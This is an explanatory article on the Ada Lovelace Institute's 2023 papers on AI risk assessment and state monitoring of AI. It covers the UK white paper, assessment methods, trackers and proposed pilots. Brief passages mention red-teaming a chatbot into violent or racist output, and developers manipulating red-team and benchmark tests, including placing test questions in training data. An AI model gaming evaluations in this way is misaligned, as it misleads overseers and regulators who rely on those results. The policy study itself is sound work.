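# The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 papers on AI assurance and government monitoring of AI

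## Who wrote the papers, and the UK policy they addressed

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published two papers on how a country can find out what effects artificial intelligence (AI) systems have on people. *AI assurance?*, with Jenny Brennan as lead author, surveys ways to assess the risks of AI systems. *Keeping an eye on AI*, with Elliot Jones as lead author, discusses how the UK state could gather its own information about AI and suggests three pilot projects. Both papers explore ways to put into practice the plans that the UK Government had set out in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

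AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system meets criteria such as laws, standards or ethical guidelines, and communicating the result. It usually deals with one system at a time. Monitoring means taking the same measurements repeatedly and in a common format, so that officials can track changes across many systems and companies.

### The institute and the commission

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. Eight organisations collaborated in founding it, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The institute's stated mission is to ensure that data and AI work for people and society, which it pursues through research and policy work. On its *Our funders*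 page, the institute credits its partners and funders with supporting its independence from government, universities and the private sector.

Government money supported both papers of July 2023, so they fit that description a little awkwardly. The money came from the Science and Analysis R&D Programme of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body. The institute acknowledges in each paper that it worked to UKRI's "initial hypotheses and output requests", which means the funder helped to shape the questions, but adds that the findings and recommendations do not represent the department's views. Neither paper includes the hypotheses, so it is hard to judge how far they influenced the work. The papers do not appear to avoid criticising the government, though. Jones objects to the government's timetable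 and writes that it lacks the tools to track AI developments.

In a third paper from the same programme, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) asked who should answer for which risks when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells the result to the public. The acknowledgements name the same DCMS programme and repeat the wording about UKRI's hypotheses, but add one supporter, the BRAID programme at the University of Edinburgh. The three papers therefore appear to belong to one commission. Jones and Andrew Strait, a colleague at the institute, contributed to all three.

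Brown's paper was published on 29 June 2023, just before the other two. Brown's main concern is that a small British firm selling an AI service may be unable to fix a fault in a model it bought from someone else. Brown therefore wants regulators to require documents that pass information down the supply chain, and channels for customers to report problems back up it.

In the white paper, the UK Government promised to analyse findings from commissioned research projects within six months. Its list of topics includes how businesses assign accountability across the life of an AI system and best practice in measuring and reporting AI risks. The list names no researchers, but these topics closely match the institute's subjects and may indicate what the government wanted from its research.

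### How the authors worked

Both papers are desk reviews. For the assurance paper, Brennan searched databases of academic and "grey" literature (reports and other documents published outside journals), found more sources through people who manage AI risk professionally, and read draft laws. Brennan acknowledges that the legal reading covered only documents available in English and concentrated on the UK and Europe. For the monitoring paper, Jones used research questions to search Google Scholar and Elicit, a research assistance tool, and then followed up the references. Neither author reports interviews, a survey or a trial of any method, so the papers show what others had proposed or tried by early 2023 but add no new evidence on whether it works.

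According to the footnotes, Brennan consulted most of the sources in February and March 2023. Jones did too, but consulted the white paper, a speech by the prime minister and a new proposal on information-sharing with AI companies in June. Jones's recommendations are therefore a few months newer than most of the literature behind them. This gap mattered more than usual because OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in mid-March.

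### Risk, impact and harm

Writers in this field often use its terms interchangeably. For the white paper, the UK Government invented a company called Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software reads application forms and shortlists candidates. Such software can save time, but it can also discriminate against groups that employers have historically passed over, because it may learn from those employers' past choices.

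The Ada Lovelace Institute separates three terms that apply here:

- An **impact** is any potential outcome of the system, good or bad. Quicker replies to applicants would be one impact, and fewer interviews for older applicants would be another.
- A **risk** concerns potential bad outcomes only. Its size depends on how serious the outcome would be and how likely it is.
- A **harm** is a bad outcome that has actually happened: a qualified applicant of 58 whom the software rejected because of age.

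Brennan also asks whose risk it is, which the definitions leave open. The company may worry most about a lawsuit or a bad headline, while the applicant stands to lose a job. An assessment that records only the company's risks could find no problems even as applicants keep losing interviews.

An impact assessment is a structured exercise, usually held before the software goes into use, in which the developers and others work out how it may help or harm people. A risk assessment is similar but covers only harmful outcomes and their likelihood. An algorithmic audit usually comes later and involves outsiders, who might feed the software pairs of job applications that differ only in the candidate's age and compare the scores. An outsider who is neither the developer nor the regulator is called a third-party assessor. Monitoring would mean collecting the same shortlisting figures every month from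 this company and its competitors, in a form that allows comparison.

Suppose Good AI Recruitment built its software on a rented foundation model, an AI model that can do many tasks and that other companies use to build products. The model's developer made it in a training run, the process in which a model learns from data. The largest runs use very large amounts of computing power, or "compute". A flaw in the model could affect recruitment, insurance and medicine at once, and the recruitment company would probably not be able to see where it came from.

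### Assurance policy before the white paper

In December 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, published a plan for AI assurance, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. The CDEI took its model from accountancy, where an independent auditor checks a company's accounts against accepted rules and investors rely on the auditor's conclusion without inspecting the books themselves.

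The CDEI says this arrangement has five elements, which fit the recruitment example fairly well. It requires three parties: the company responsible for the software, the assessor, and an employer deciding whether to buy it. They need an agreed subject matter, such as the shortlists the software produces, and suitable criteria, which might come from equality law or a technical standard on bias. The assessor then gathers enough relevant evidence and states a conclusion.

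The CDEI hoped to produce "justified trust" in this way. People can be harmed by trusting an untrustworthy system, or miss out on the benefits of a sound one because they distrust it. To avoid both errors, someone has to find out whether the system deserves trust and explain the finding to people who lack the expertise to check it. The techniques range from impact assessment, which relies on judgement and suits uncertain effects, to formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a precise requirement. No technique covers everything. For example, according to the CDEI, formal verification cannot guarantee that a system's outputs are fair, because fairness is too ambiguous.

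The CDEI also had an economic motive. It cited research that had found 890 firms with 30,000 staff already working on data assurance in the UK, and it expected AI assurance to become a significant industry too. But it described the existing market as fragmented and at an early stage. It set out six areas for work: demand for assurance, the supply of services, standards, professional skills, regulation and independent research. Demand was the weak point, because companies had reason to buy checks that would help their reputation and to leave other risks unexamined, which the CDEI called "ethics washing".

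In the roadmap's list of techniques, the CDEI defines risk assessment as a search for risks to the business that carries it out, such as damage to its reputation, whereas Brennan uses the term in the institute's paper to mean a search for harm to people and society. Two organisations could therefore both report doing a "risk assessment" after looking at quite different things.

The white paper continued this policy but did little to strengthen it. The UK Government promised a collection of case studies of assurance techniques for spring 2023 and encouraged regulators to promote technical standards. Some areas of law already imposed duties. Data protection rules, for instance, required impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. But the government proposed no general duty to have AI systems assessed, and it relied largely on encouragement to grow the market that the CDEI had described.

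### The March 2023 white paper

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It rests on five principles:

- safety, which also takes in security and reliable performance
- transparency about how an organisation uses AI, and decisions that people can understand, both to a degree that suits the risk
- fairness, which includes respect for people's legal rights
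- clear lines of accountability for those who supply or use a system
- a way for people to challenge an AI decision that harms them

None of the five principles had legal force of its own. Regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, were to apply them using their existing powers. The UK Government expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but said it might not do so if the voluntary approach worked.

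The government argued for this design on the grounds that risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one used in medical diagnosis, and a health regulator knows more about diagnosis than a new AI regulator would. Ministers also feared that early legislation would hold back innovation. But some regulators had told the government that they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles, and its own research had found gaps in many regulators' technical expertise.

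The government conceded that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit, but it judged specific regulation premature. It proposed to monitor the models closely, possibly by tracking the compute used to train them, while a new Foundation Model Taskforce built national capability.

More than 130 organisations and individuals had responded to an earlier policy paper in 2022, and many of them asked for more coordination among the many regulators than the government had planned. In response, the white paper proposed "central functions", support tasks that central government would carry out for the regulators. Its executive summary lists six, and a longer list in the main text adds a seventh, helping regulators apply the principles consistently.

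| Central function | What the government planned to do | Who hoped to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluation | Check whether the regulatory framework works and whether it supports innovation | Neither author |
| Risk assessment across sectors | Keep a register of AI risks, rank them and find those that no regulator covers | Brennan and Jones |
| Horizon scanning | Follow new trends in AI with help from industry and researchers | Jones |
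| Support for innovators | Run testbeds and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products with regulators' help | Jones |
| Education and awareness | Give guidance to businesses and the public | Neither author |
| International interoperability | Keep UK rules compatible with those of other countries | Neither author |

Brennan hoped the risk function would bring some order to a confusing collection of assessment methods. Jones wanted the three functions marked in the table to supply information about AI itself. The function with "monitoring" in its name is not one of the three. The government designed it mainly to monitor its own framework, by checking whether the principles were working and whether the burden on business was proportionate. Even if it did this well, ministers might still know little about what AI companies were building.

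The timetable had three stages. In the first six months, the government would respond to its consultation, issue the principles to regulators and publish a plan for the central functions. Between six and twelve months, it would agree partnerships with organisations that could help deliver the first of these functions. It promised a first version of all the functions, a draft risk register and a first evaluation report only after "12 months or more", which meant the end of March 2024 at the earliest. Both of the institute's papers appeared after the consultation closed on 21 June 2023, too late to serve as formal responses.

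Jones objected to the wait. AI was developing quickly, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the government needed systematic information at once to decide its future rules. Ministers had justified the absence of legislation by the need for a stronger evidence base, but they scheduled much of the system for gathering that evidence last. The government could fairly reply that it meant to build on work already under way in other bodies, and that the partnerships would start some of the functions sooner, but this only partly answers the objection. Jones proposed starting straight away with small pilots, each with a clear scope and enough staff and money to complete its work.

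## "AI assurance?": how risks are assessed and what would make assessments count

The register of AI risks that the UK Government promised in its white paper would need some way of sorting them. In *AI assurance?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute describes four that researchers were already using:

- the type of harm, such as discrimination, physical injury or a breach of human rights
- the scenario, such as a system failure or deliberate misuse
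- the technology, since language models and deepfakes, for example, each have well-known problems
- the field of use, such as healthcare or education

In some of the scenarios, a system causes harm without malfunctioning. A social media company may design an algorithm to collect data on its users' behaviour, which threatens their privacy even when the algorithm works as intended. A system can also cause harm when someone uses it outside the setting its developers had in mind.

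The same risk can appear on all four lists. For example, recruitment software that marks down older applicants counts as discrimination, a system failure, a known weakness of models that learn from past decisions, and a hiring problem. The lists may help an assessor think of risks to look for, but they cannot show how likely or serious a risk is in a particular product.

### Five components and ten methods

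Brennan found no standard method for assessing AI risks, but most of the methods in the survey share five components:

1. Risk identification. The assessors answer a set of questions about what could go wrong, often in a workshop.
2. Risk prioritisation. They rank the risks by likelihood, size and who would suffer, using either scores or written descriptions.
3. Mitigation planning. They write down what they will do about each risk. If a risk is too great, the plan may be to abandon the system.
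4. Risk monitoring. They decide when to look again: at a fixed date, at a stage of development or after a significant change. Because it is hard to say how large a change has to be, many methods add a fixed date as a backstop.
5. Communication. They publish the findings, or at least some of them.

Prioritising risks is subjective, so it matters who does it. In Canada the project team ranks them, whereas the process designed for the National Health Service (NHS) gives patients, doctors and nurses a say. The table compares all ten methods as they stood in 2023.

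| Method | Who carries it out | When | Published? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | The public body itself | At the start of design and again before use | Yes | Yes, for public bodies |
| Dutch fundamental rights and algorithm impact assessment | A mixed team in the public body | Before a decision to use an algorithm | Linked from a public register | No |
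| Human rights impact assessment in the technology industry | Usually an outside firm | Varies, often after launch | Sometimes | No |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment | An internal team | Before development, then yearly | No | Not by law |
| Council of Europe's human rights framework (HUDERAF) | The project team, which consults people affected | Throughout, from the design phase | Recommended | No, though a draft treaty referred to it |
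| Alan Turing Institute's stakeholder impact assessment | The project team, with public consultation | At design, after development and after launch | Unclear | No |
| NHS algorithmic impact assessment | The project team, with patients and the public | Before access to NHS data | Recommended | Planned as a condition of access |
| SMACTR, an internal audit framework from Google researchers | Internal staff | Before launch | Optional | No |
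| AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute, NIST | Developers, vendors and others | Throughout | Optional | No |
| Data protection risk toolkit of the UK Information Commissioner's Office | Organisations that use AI | At several stages | Unclear | No |

Only the human rights assessments usually have an outsider in charge. In almost every other case, the people who want the system to go ahead also judge its risks. The survey records four of the ten methods in established use: the Canadian and Dutch assessments, the human rights assessments and Microsoft's. The Turing method was being trialled, and for the rest Brennan found plans, proposals or no documented use. NIST had only just published its framework, so its lack of examples proves little. But a regulator choosing from this table in 2023 would mostly have had to compare designs rather than results.

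### How Canada and Microsoft assess their systems

Canadian public bodies must complete the assessment for systems that help make administrative decisions about the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. When Brennan surveyed it, the questionnaire had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. By May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

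The risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the mitigation questions up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the system on one of four levels, from "little to no impact" (up to 25%) to "very high impact" (above 75%). The level determines what the department must do, including what kind of peer review it needs and how much humans must be involved in decisions.

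Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it on Level III, high impact. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves down to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no reduction. A department near the threshold therefore has a strong reason to find one more point.

The Secretariat also tells departments that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, which seems harder to defend. On risk questions, a department that knows little about its system could end up with a lower risk score than one that has investigated thoroughly. The rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot describe.

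Canada at least publishes the completed assessments, so outsiders can spot such problems. Its employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have used the process, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), and the Secretariat has repeatedly revised the questions and scoring.

Microsoft's assessment covers similar topics. One employee leads it, with help from colleagues, and fills in a template with five sections: an overview of the project, its intended uses, its possible adverse impacts, its data requirements and a summary. The team does this before development starts and reviews the answers every year and whenever it adds a new use or prepares a wider release. This schedule is more demanding than those of many of the public-sector methods. But Microsoft publishes only the blank template, so nobody outside the company can tell how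 well its teams complete it or whether a bad result has ever stopped a product.

### Two assessments in detail

The National Medical Imaging Platform was to give researchers access to NHS medical images for developing AI. The institute designed an assessment for the platform with NHS England's AI Lab, so Brennan was partly describing her employer's work.

A team that wants the images first works through on its own how its system might help or harm people. After an initial filter of the applications, patients and members of the public discuss the project in a workshop and raise effects that the developers may have missed. The team submits both sets of findings with its application, along with its plans for reducing the risks. A data-access committee then decides whether the team gets the images, which gives teams a reason to do the assessment well, since one that does poor work may not get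 them. The institute recommends publishing the assessment afterwards and revisiting it as the project develops.

Google's celebrity recognition service, which lets selected media companies search their pictures and videos for famous actors and athletes, had no such gatekeeper. While developing it, Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess its effects on human rights. BSR found risks to privacy, freedom of expression, security, children's rights, non-discrimination and access to culture. It advised Google to include only people who had voluntarily sought media attention, and advised customers to assess their own uses of the service.

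This advice was specific enough to act on, but BSR assessed the service only once, before launch and based on hypothetical uses. There was no clear requirement to study how customers used it afterwards. BSR published only a summary of its report, and Brennan could not establish whether Google passed the advice on to customers or told the celebrities in the database about it. The comparison with the NHS is a little unfair, though, because Google's assessment had taken place and the NHS process was still a plan.

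### Why an assessment needs other checks

A team can describe a risk accurately and then do nothing about it. For this reason the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that assessment alone does not reduce risk, and that other people need ways to verify what the team found and did. "Audit" is the usual word for this, but people use it for four different activities:

- a technical audit, which tests one specific hypothesis about a system, usually by comparing its inputs with its outputs
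- a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks that the developers have completed the steps the law requires
- a regulatory inspection, in which a regulator uses legal powers to investigate a system
- a sociotechnical audit, which looks at the system's effects on the society around it and in practice resembles an impact assessment

These usually take place once a system is in use, so they can find harms that nobody predicted. Ethics committees can step in earlier. West Midlands Police, for instance, has a data ethics committee that reviews its projects.

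Another approach is red teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. Anthropic, an AI company, recruited online workers to provoke a chatbot into recommending violence or making racist statements. Brennan notes that red teaming had no agreed standards and that its risks fall on the workers, many of them poorly paid. The institute later became more sceptical of such tests. Its researchers found that developers could manipulate both red teaming and standard benchmark tests of foundation models, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

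The remaining tools are mostly documents. Safety checklists remind a team to consider known risks but offer little help in weighing them. Model cards describe how a model works, how its developers tested it and what it is for, and datasheets do the same for a dataset. Both are useful to companies that build on someone else's model. Public registers list the AI systems that public bodies use, and cities including Amsterdam and Helsinki have tried them. These documents don't make a system safer by themselves, but an auditor would struggle to start without them.

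### Seven conditions for a working system

Companies first need a reason to assess their systems. Brennan lists possible incentives, including legal duties, conditions attached to public contracts and data access, and prizes. Her other requirements concern whether anyone could do the assessments well and check them.

Few case studies of assessments had been published, which made it hard to learn what good practice looks like. There were also no agreed standards, so any developer could claim to have done an assessment without the public knowing what that meant. Technical standards bodies could write standards, but critics doubted that they had the right mix of skills or answered to the people affected. Guidance for particular sectors, such as social care or recruitment, would cover what a general method leaves out. Technology companies would also need staff who can run discussions with affected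 people, a skill more common in policy, design and anthropology than in software.

Regulators would need more money and clearer powers. The Competition and Markets Authority had built up some capacity over the years, but other regulators with relevant expertise had too few resources to regulate AI.

The last condition is support for third-party assessors. Many of the best-known assessments came from civil society groups, academics and journalists who worked without permission from the companies they assessed. The Markup, a news organisation, found for example that Facebook was receiving sensitive medical information from hospital websites. Such outsiders are independent, but they often lack money and access to the systems. The institute wants governments to give them stronger rights to data.

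The survey contains little evidence that any of the ten methods has prevented harm. Even in the Google case, where BSR gave concrete advice, nobody appears to have measured its effect. Brennan acknowledges this gap and calls for case studies that document how an assessment changed a system's design and outcomes. She also lists how publishing assessments affects public trust as an open question. But the institute also says that the government urgently needs to standardise assessment, which is awkward to recommend before anyone knows which methods work.

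A reasonable defence is that companies have little reason to publish their assessments voluntarily, so a government that waits for case studies may wait a long time. Canada's legal duty has produced a public record that researchers can examine, while Microsoft's private process has not. This seems a good argument for compulsory publication, at least in the public sector, but a weaker one for any particular questionnaire.

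Brennan does not rank the seven conditions or estimate their costs, so a minister who could fund only one could not tell from the survey whether to choose regulators or independent assessors. She also leaves open whether private firms should have the same obligations as public bodies. The institute has since partly answered this for companies that build AI. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel these companies to give access to their models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

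### What became of the duties and pilots

When the survey appeared, the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to require fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk systems. The Act, adopted in June 2024, requires them from only some of the organisations that use such systems.

The first amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that they postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment. The new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products. The rights assessments belong with these obligations, so they appear to face the same delay. The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements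 start, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Brennan had named the lack of standards as an obstacle three years earlier.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, approved its assessment method, HUDERIA, in February 2025. A year later it approved materials for the part that analyses a system's context. HUDERIA remains non-binding guidance, and countries that join the related AI treaty may adapt it or use only parts of it.

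The treaty has not taken effect. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including three from its member states. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the UK, but Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs all three member-state ratifications.

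The UK Government announced the NHS pilot in February 2022, but no results from it appear to be public. This is unfortunate, because the pilot could have shown whether developers behave differently when a committee can refuse them data.

### Assurance as a profession

In July 2025, the institute published another study of third-party assessors, this time with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession, with training, certificates and codes of conduct. They interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025.

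The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, and that a team is more likely than one person to have all three. They agreed much less about what assurers should do. Some wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a formal process with defined consequences, while others used it loosely because clients understood it. Many thought their own organisation was the best one to issue certificates, which is a reason to treat their support for certification with some care.

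Interviewees also criticised existing standards. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, often checks only whether a company has a process. One auditor complained that a company could meet some of the criteria by doing "the littlest amount" or "an enormous amount". New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the law prescribes a measure that compares outcomes between groups and ignores whether the software is accurate, so a tool could pass while choosing poor candidates from every group. Some still saw the law as a useful start, while others feared that weak rules would turn assurance into a formality.

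Clients may not be able to tell whether a certificate is rigorous, and experienced assessors may not bother to get one, which could make it a sign of inexperience. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different skills, so that someone could qualify in technical testing or legal evaluation and add other skills later. The UK Government has since listed professional certification as one option for improving the quality of assurance, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*.

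The larger difficulty is demand for assurance. In 2023 the institute looked mainly to governments to create incentives. By 2025 governments were moving towards deregulation, and Groves and colleagues placed more emphasis on the market, where a company might pay for assurance to win customers or reassure investors. They cite Volvo, which designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959, tested it extensively and gave up its patent rights. Other manufacturers then adopted the seatbelt, and governments made it compulsory. They also cite Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

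Groves and colleagues advise showing clients that assurance serves their business. This works well when a fault hurts both the company and the public. For example, a cancer-detection model that misses tumours in older women is both unsafe and a bad product. It works less well for recruitment software that suits the employer but wrongly rejects applicants the employer will never meet. Groves and colleagues accept that assurers must look at such risks too, but a paying client may have little interest in them. Two interviewees doubted that companies would have enough incentive without regulation and legal liability, and one auditor proposed compulsory annual audits from 2027. Groves and colleagues also acknowledge that there is still no definitive evidence about which assurance activities work, or under what conditions.

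## "Keeping an eye on AI": what the state could measure, and three pilots

An assurance report covers one product. A minister who wants to know how many employers use recruitment software, or whether complaints about it are rising, would have to piece the answer together from reports that use different methods and often stay private. In *Keeping an eye on AI*, Jones asks how the UK Government could collect this kind of information itself.

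### Why the state would want its own figures

Jones mainly compares government monitoring of AI to inflation statistics. Statisticians collect thousands of prices and reduce them to one estimate, which helps officials set policy and the public understand the economy. Governments did something similar with COVID-19 dashboards. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the UK had nothing comparable for AI and so depended on what companies chose to publish.

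In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute behind it, and details of the training data and method, citing competition and safety. Jones accepts that a company may have good grounds for secrecy, such as slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, but objects to the company alone deciding. In Jones's view, an elected government has the legitimacy to decide which information is too hazardous to release.

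There are two further arguments for monitoring. A government that learns about a technology late may legislate in haste after an accident. And if it does not know how far other countries have got, it may join an unnecessary race to deploy powerful systems.

Much of this case had been made before. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark used the inflation comparison and proposed that governments start with small pilots, including a national record of harms caused by AI. Jones credits them and adopts their definitions of measurement and monitoring.

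Whittlestone and Clark use facial recognition to explain the difference between the two. In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later, the US standards institute NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found large gaps between groups. Both studies measured performance at one point in time, but companies keep updating their products, so the results may go out of date. Whittlestone and Clark therefore wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

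The two proposals differ over access to companies' secrets. Apart from some security work, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to study published research and products any customer could buy, and ruled out privileged access to internal information. This was reasonable in 2021, when AI companies still tended to publish the compute and design of their large models. By 2023 this restriction would have left officials without the basic facts about GPT-4, which may be why Jones asks for more access.

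### Five kinds of information

Jones sorts the things a government could measure into five categories:

- inputs, such as the compute, data and energy that go into a system
- facts about the model and its data, such as who developed it and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has
- the process behind it, such as which tests the developer ran and whether an ethics committee reviewed the work
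- outputs and outcomes, such as the number of users or of recorded accidents
- externalities, or wider side effects, such as carbon emissions and the loss of skills among people who rely on the system

Some of these would be much easier to collect than others. A developer already knows how much compute it used and which tests it ran, but nobody has a ready way to measure lost skills. Jones hopes that measuring side effects would be a step towards making companies pay for them, for example by charging them the full carbon cost of developing a model. The paper doesn't rank the five categories or propose units for them.

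### Why benchmarks and existing trackers fall short

AI companies already measure their systems with benchmarks, standard tests that give each system a score. Jones thinks these are useful but a poor basis for policy. Companies do not always publish their results. A system may score well because its developers put the test questions into its training data, by accident or on purpose, and outsiders often cannot repeat the test to check. There were also no consistent tests for bias. Even without these problems, a score measures only how well a system does a set task, and is little guide to what happens when an employer or a hospital uses it. Jones suggests that governments help to design benchmarks and encourage companies to publish the results routinely, along with their limitations.

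Other organisations take a broader view. The table gives the seven trackers that Jones examined, as they stood in early 2023.

| Tracker | Who runs it | What it follows | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Two authors with a venture capital background | Research, industry, talent and policy, once a year | Dates quickly and may reflect investors' concerns |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Research, investment, policy and social impact, once a year | Dates quickly |
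| State of AI Report Compute Index | The State of AI Report's authors | Large clusters of chips, and the chips that researchers use | Narrow, irregular and reliant on public statements |
| Epoch's database | Epoch, a non-profit research group | Compute, data, cost and size of over 500 models since 1950 | Relies on estimates and misses unreleased or undocumented models |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Reported failures and harms | Favours cases that reach the news |
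| Metaculus | A forecasting company | Crowd predictions about AI | Few forecasts on some questions, from people of unclear expertise |
| AI Watch | The European Commission | AI in Europe | Says little about other regions, and its dashboards are not live |

Several of these projects depended on volunteers or on small organisations that might not continue. They also had to rely on public information. When a company does not disclose its compute, Epoch's staff estimate it from other evidence, which gets harder as companies publish less. The AI Incident Database will probably include a spectacular failure, but it could miss recruitment software that marks every older applicant down slightly, because that may never make the news.

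### What only a government can do

A government can fill some of these gaps because it can compel disclosure and keep secrets. It could require developers to report compute and training data in a standard form, and require cloud companies to ask for this documentation before they let a customer train a model. If publishing the information would be dangerous or expose personal data, officials could receive it in confidence.

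Jones would begin by having regulators offer companies advice on the rules in exchange for early warning of new systems. If companies did not cooperate, the government could legally require them to disclose systems above some level of risk, measured for example by compute.

Regulators would collect some of the information instead of central government. For example, the regulators of medicines and of health and care services already deal with the makers of diagnostic devices, so they are better placed to find out how hospitals use AI in diagnosis. Jones lists eight tools that regulators could use.

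| Tool | Before or after deployment | What regulators could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for model cards and datasheets | Before | A system's data, limits and intended use | Hard to enforce on foreign companies |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Before | How a new product behaves in a controlled trial | Expensive, and participants may be untypical |
| Advisory services run by several agencies | Before | Which products are on the way | Agencies have to share what they learn |
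| Inspection and audit | After | Whether a system behaves as its developer claims | Too many systems to inspect more than a fraction |
| Whistleblower protection | After | Practices that a company hides | Depends on individuals coming forward |
| Whistleblower rewards | After | The same, from staff who need a stronger incentive | May tempt people to wait for a bigger fine |
| Incident reporting | After | Patterns in accidents and misuse | Companies may under-report |
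| Ombudsman | After | Complaints from the public | Costly, and may lack power to enforce decisions |

Some of the evidence for these tools is weaker than it first appears. Jones notes that two UK financial regulators found no evidence in 2014 that paying whistleblowers brought in more or better disclosures. For incident reporting, Jones cites a survey from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), in which 152 people ranked it third among 13 priorities for regulators. Only 56 of them had ever taken part in an audit of an AI system. The rest included researchers and campaigners, so the ranking reflects opinion in the field more than experience of auditing.

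Jones reports that one developing economy took 18 months to develop a sandbox and that richer countries typically need at least six months. These figures come from a study of financial technology, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), which gives the 18 months as only the time spent so far. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need.

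Cambridge Judge Business School also describes a cheaper option, the innovation office, which answers companies' questions about the rules and can open with two or three staff. Over half of the regulators said that before they had an innovation office, they knew little about how many financial technology start-ups were operating in their country or what those companies sold. The UK Government has a similar problem with AI. An innovation office may therefore be a better first step than a sandbox for a regulator that mainly wants information.

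An ombudsman would probably come later, if at all. The major British schemes have budgets from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million for the Financial Ombudsman Service. But an ombudsman can get results. In 2018, Sweden's Equality Ombudsman investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm calculated credit risk for people over 60, and the bank changed its rules.

### A central body for foundation models

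Foundation models complicate this division of labour. In March 2023, Duolingo, Khan Academy and Be My Eyes announced products built on GPT-4, for language learners, school pupils and people with poor sight. If each sector's regulator investigated the model separately, OpenAI would face overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands, and no regulator would see the pattern across sectors.

Jones proposes a central body that would deal directly with the developers of foundation models. Regulators would report problems they found in their own sectors to this body. It would check whether the same fault kept appearing, ask the developer about it and share the reply.

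Jones places the body within government but does not specify its legal powers, its size or whether it could order a developer to fix a fault. Without that last power, it might find the source of a problem and be unable to do anything about it.

### The three pilots

Jones proposed three pilots. In a companion briefing, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute also recommended investing in pilots.

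A **national incident repository** would be a public record of harms, failures and unintended effects of AI systems in use, and of potential risks from systems still in development. It would build on the AI Incident Database but add cases that regulators know about and the public may not.

In support, Jones cites a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should report accidents and near misses to the state. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues ran the survey in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They chose 92 people for their expertise, and about half of those who replied worked at these companies, which makes the agreement more striking. But the statement was about reports to "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs", so someone could agree with it and still oppose a public record.

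Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. This suggests that following up on incidents matters as much as recording them, but Jones does not explain who would act on the repository's findings.

The government would regularly gather figures on how much compute organisations use and expect to need, and might publish them. The figures would cover both training and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). Officials could draw on company accounts, import duties, export controls and information that companies volunteer. The results could later form the basis for compulsory reporting.

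Compute is attractive to measure because it is easier to count than talent or ideas. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues add in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that it is concentrated in few places and hard to duplicate. They criticised the government-commissioned review for recommending investment in compute but including almost nothing on how to govern its use.

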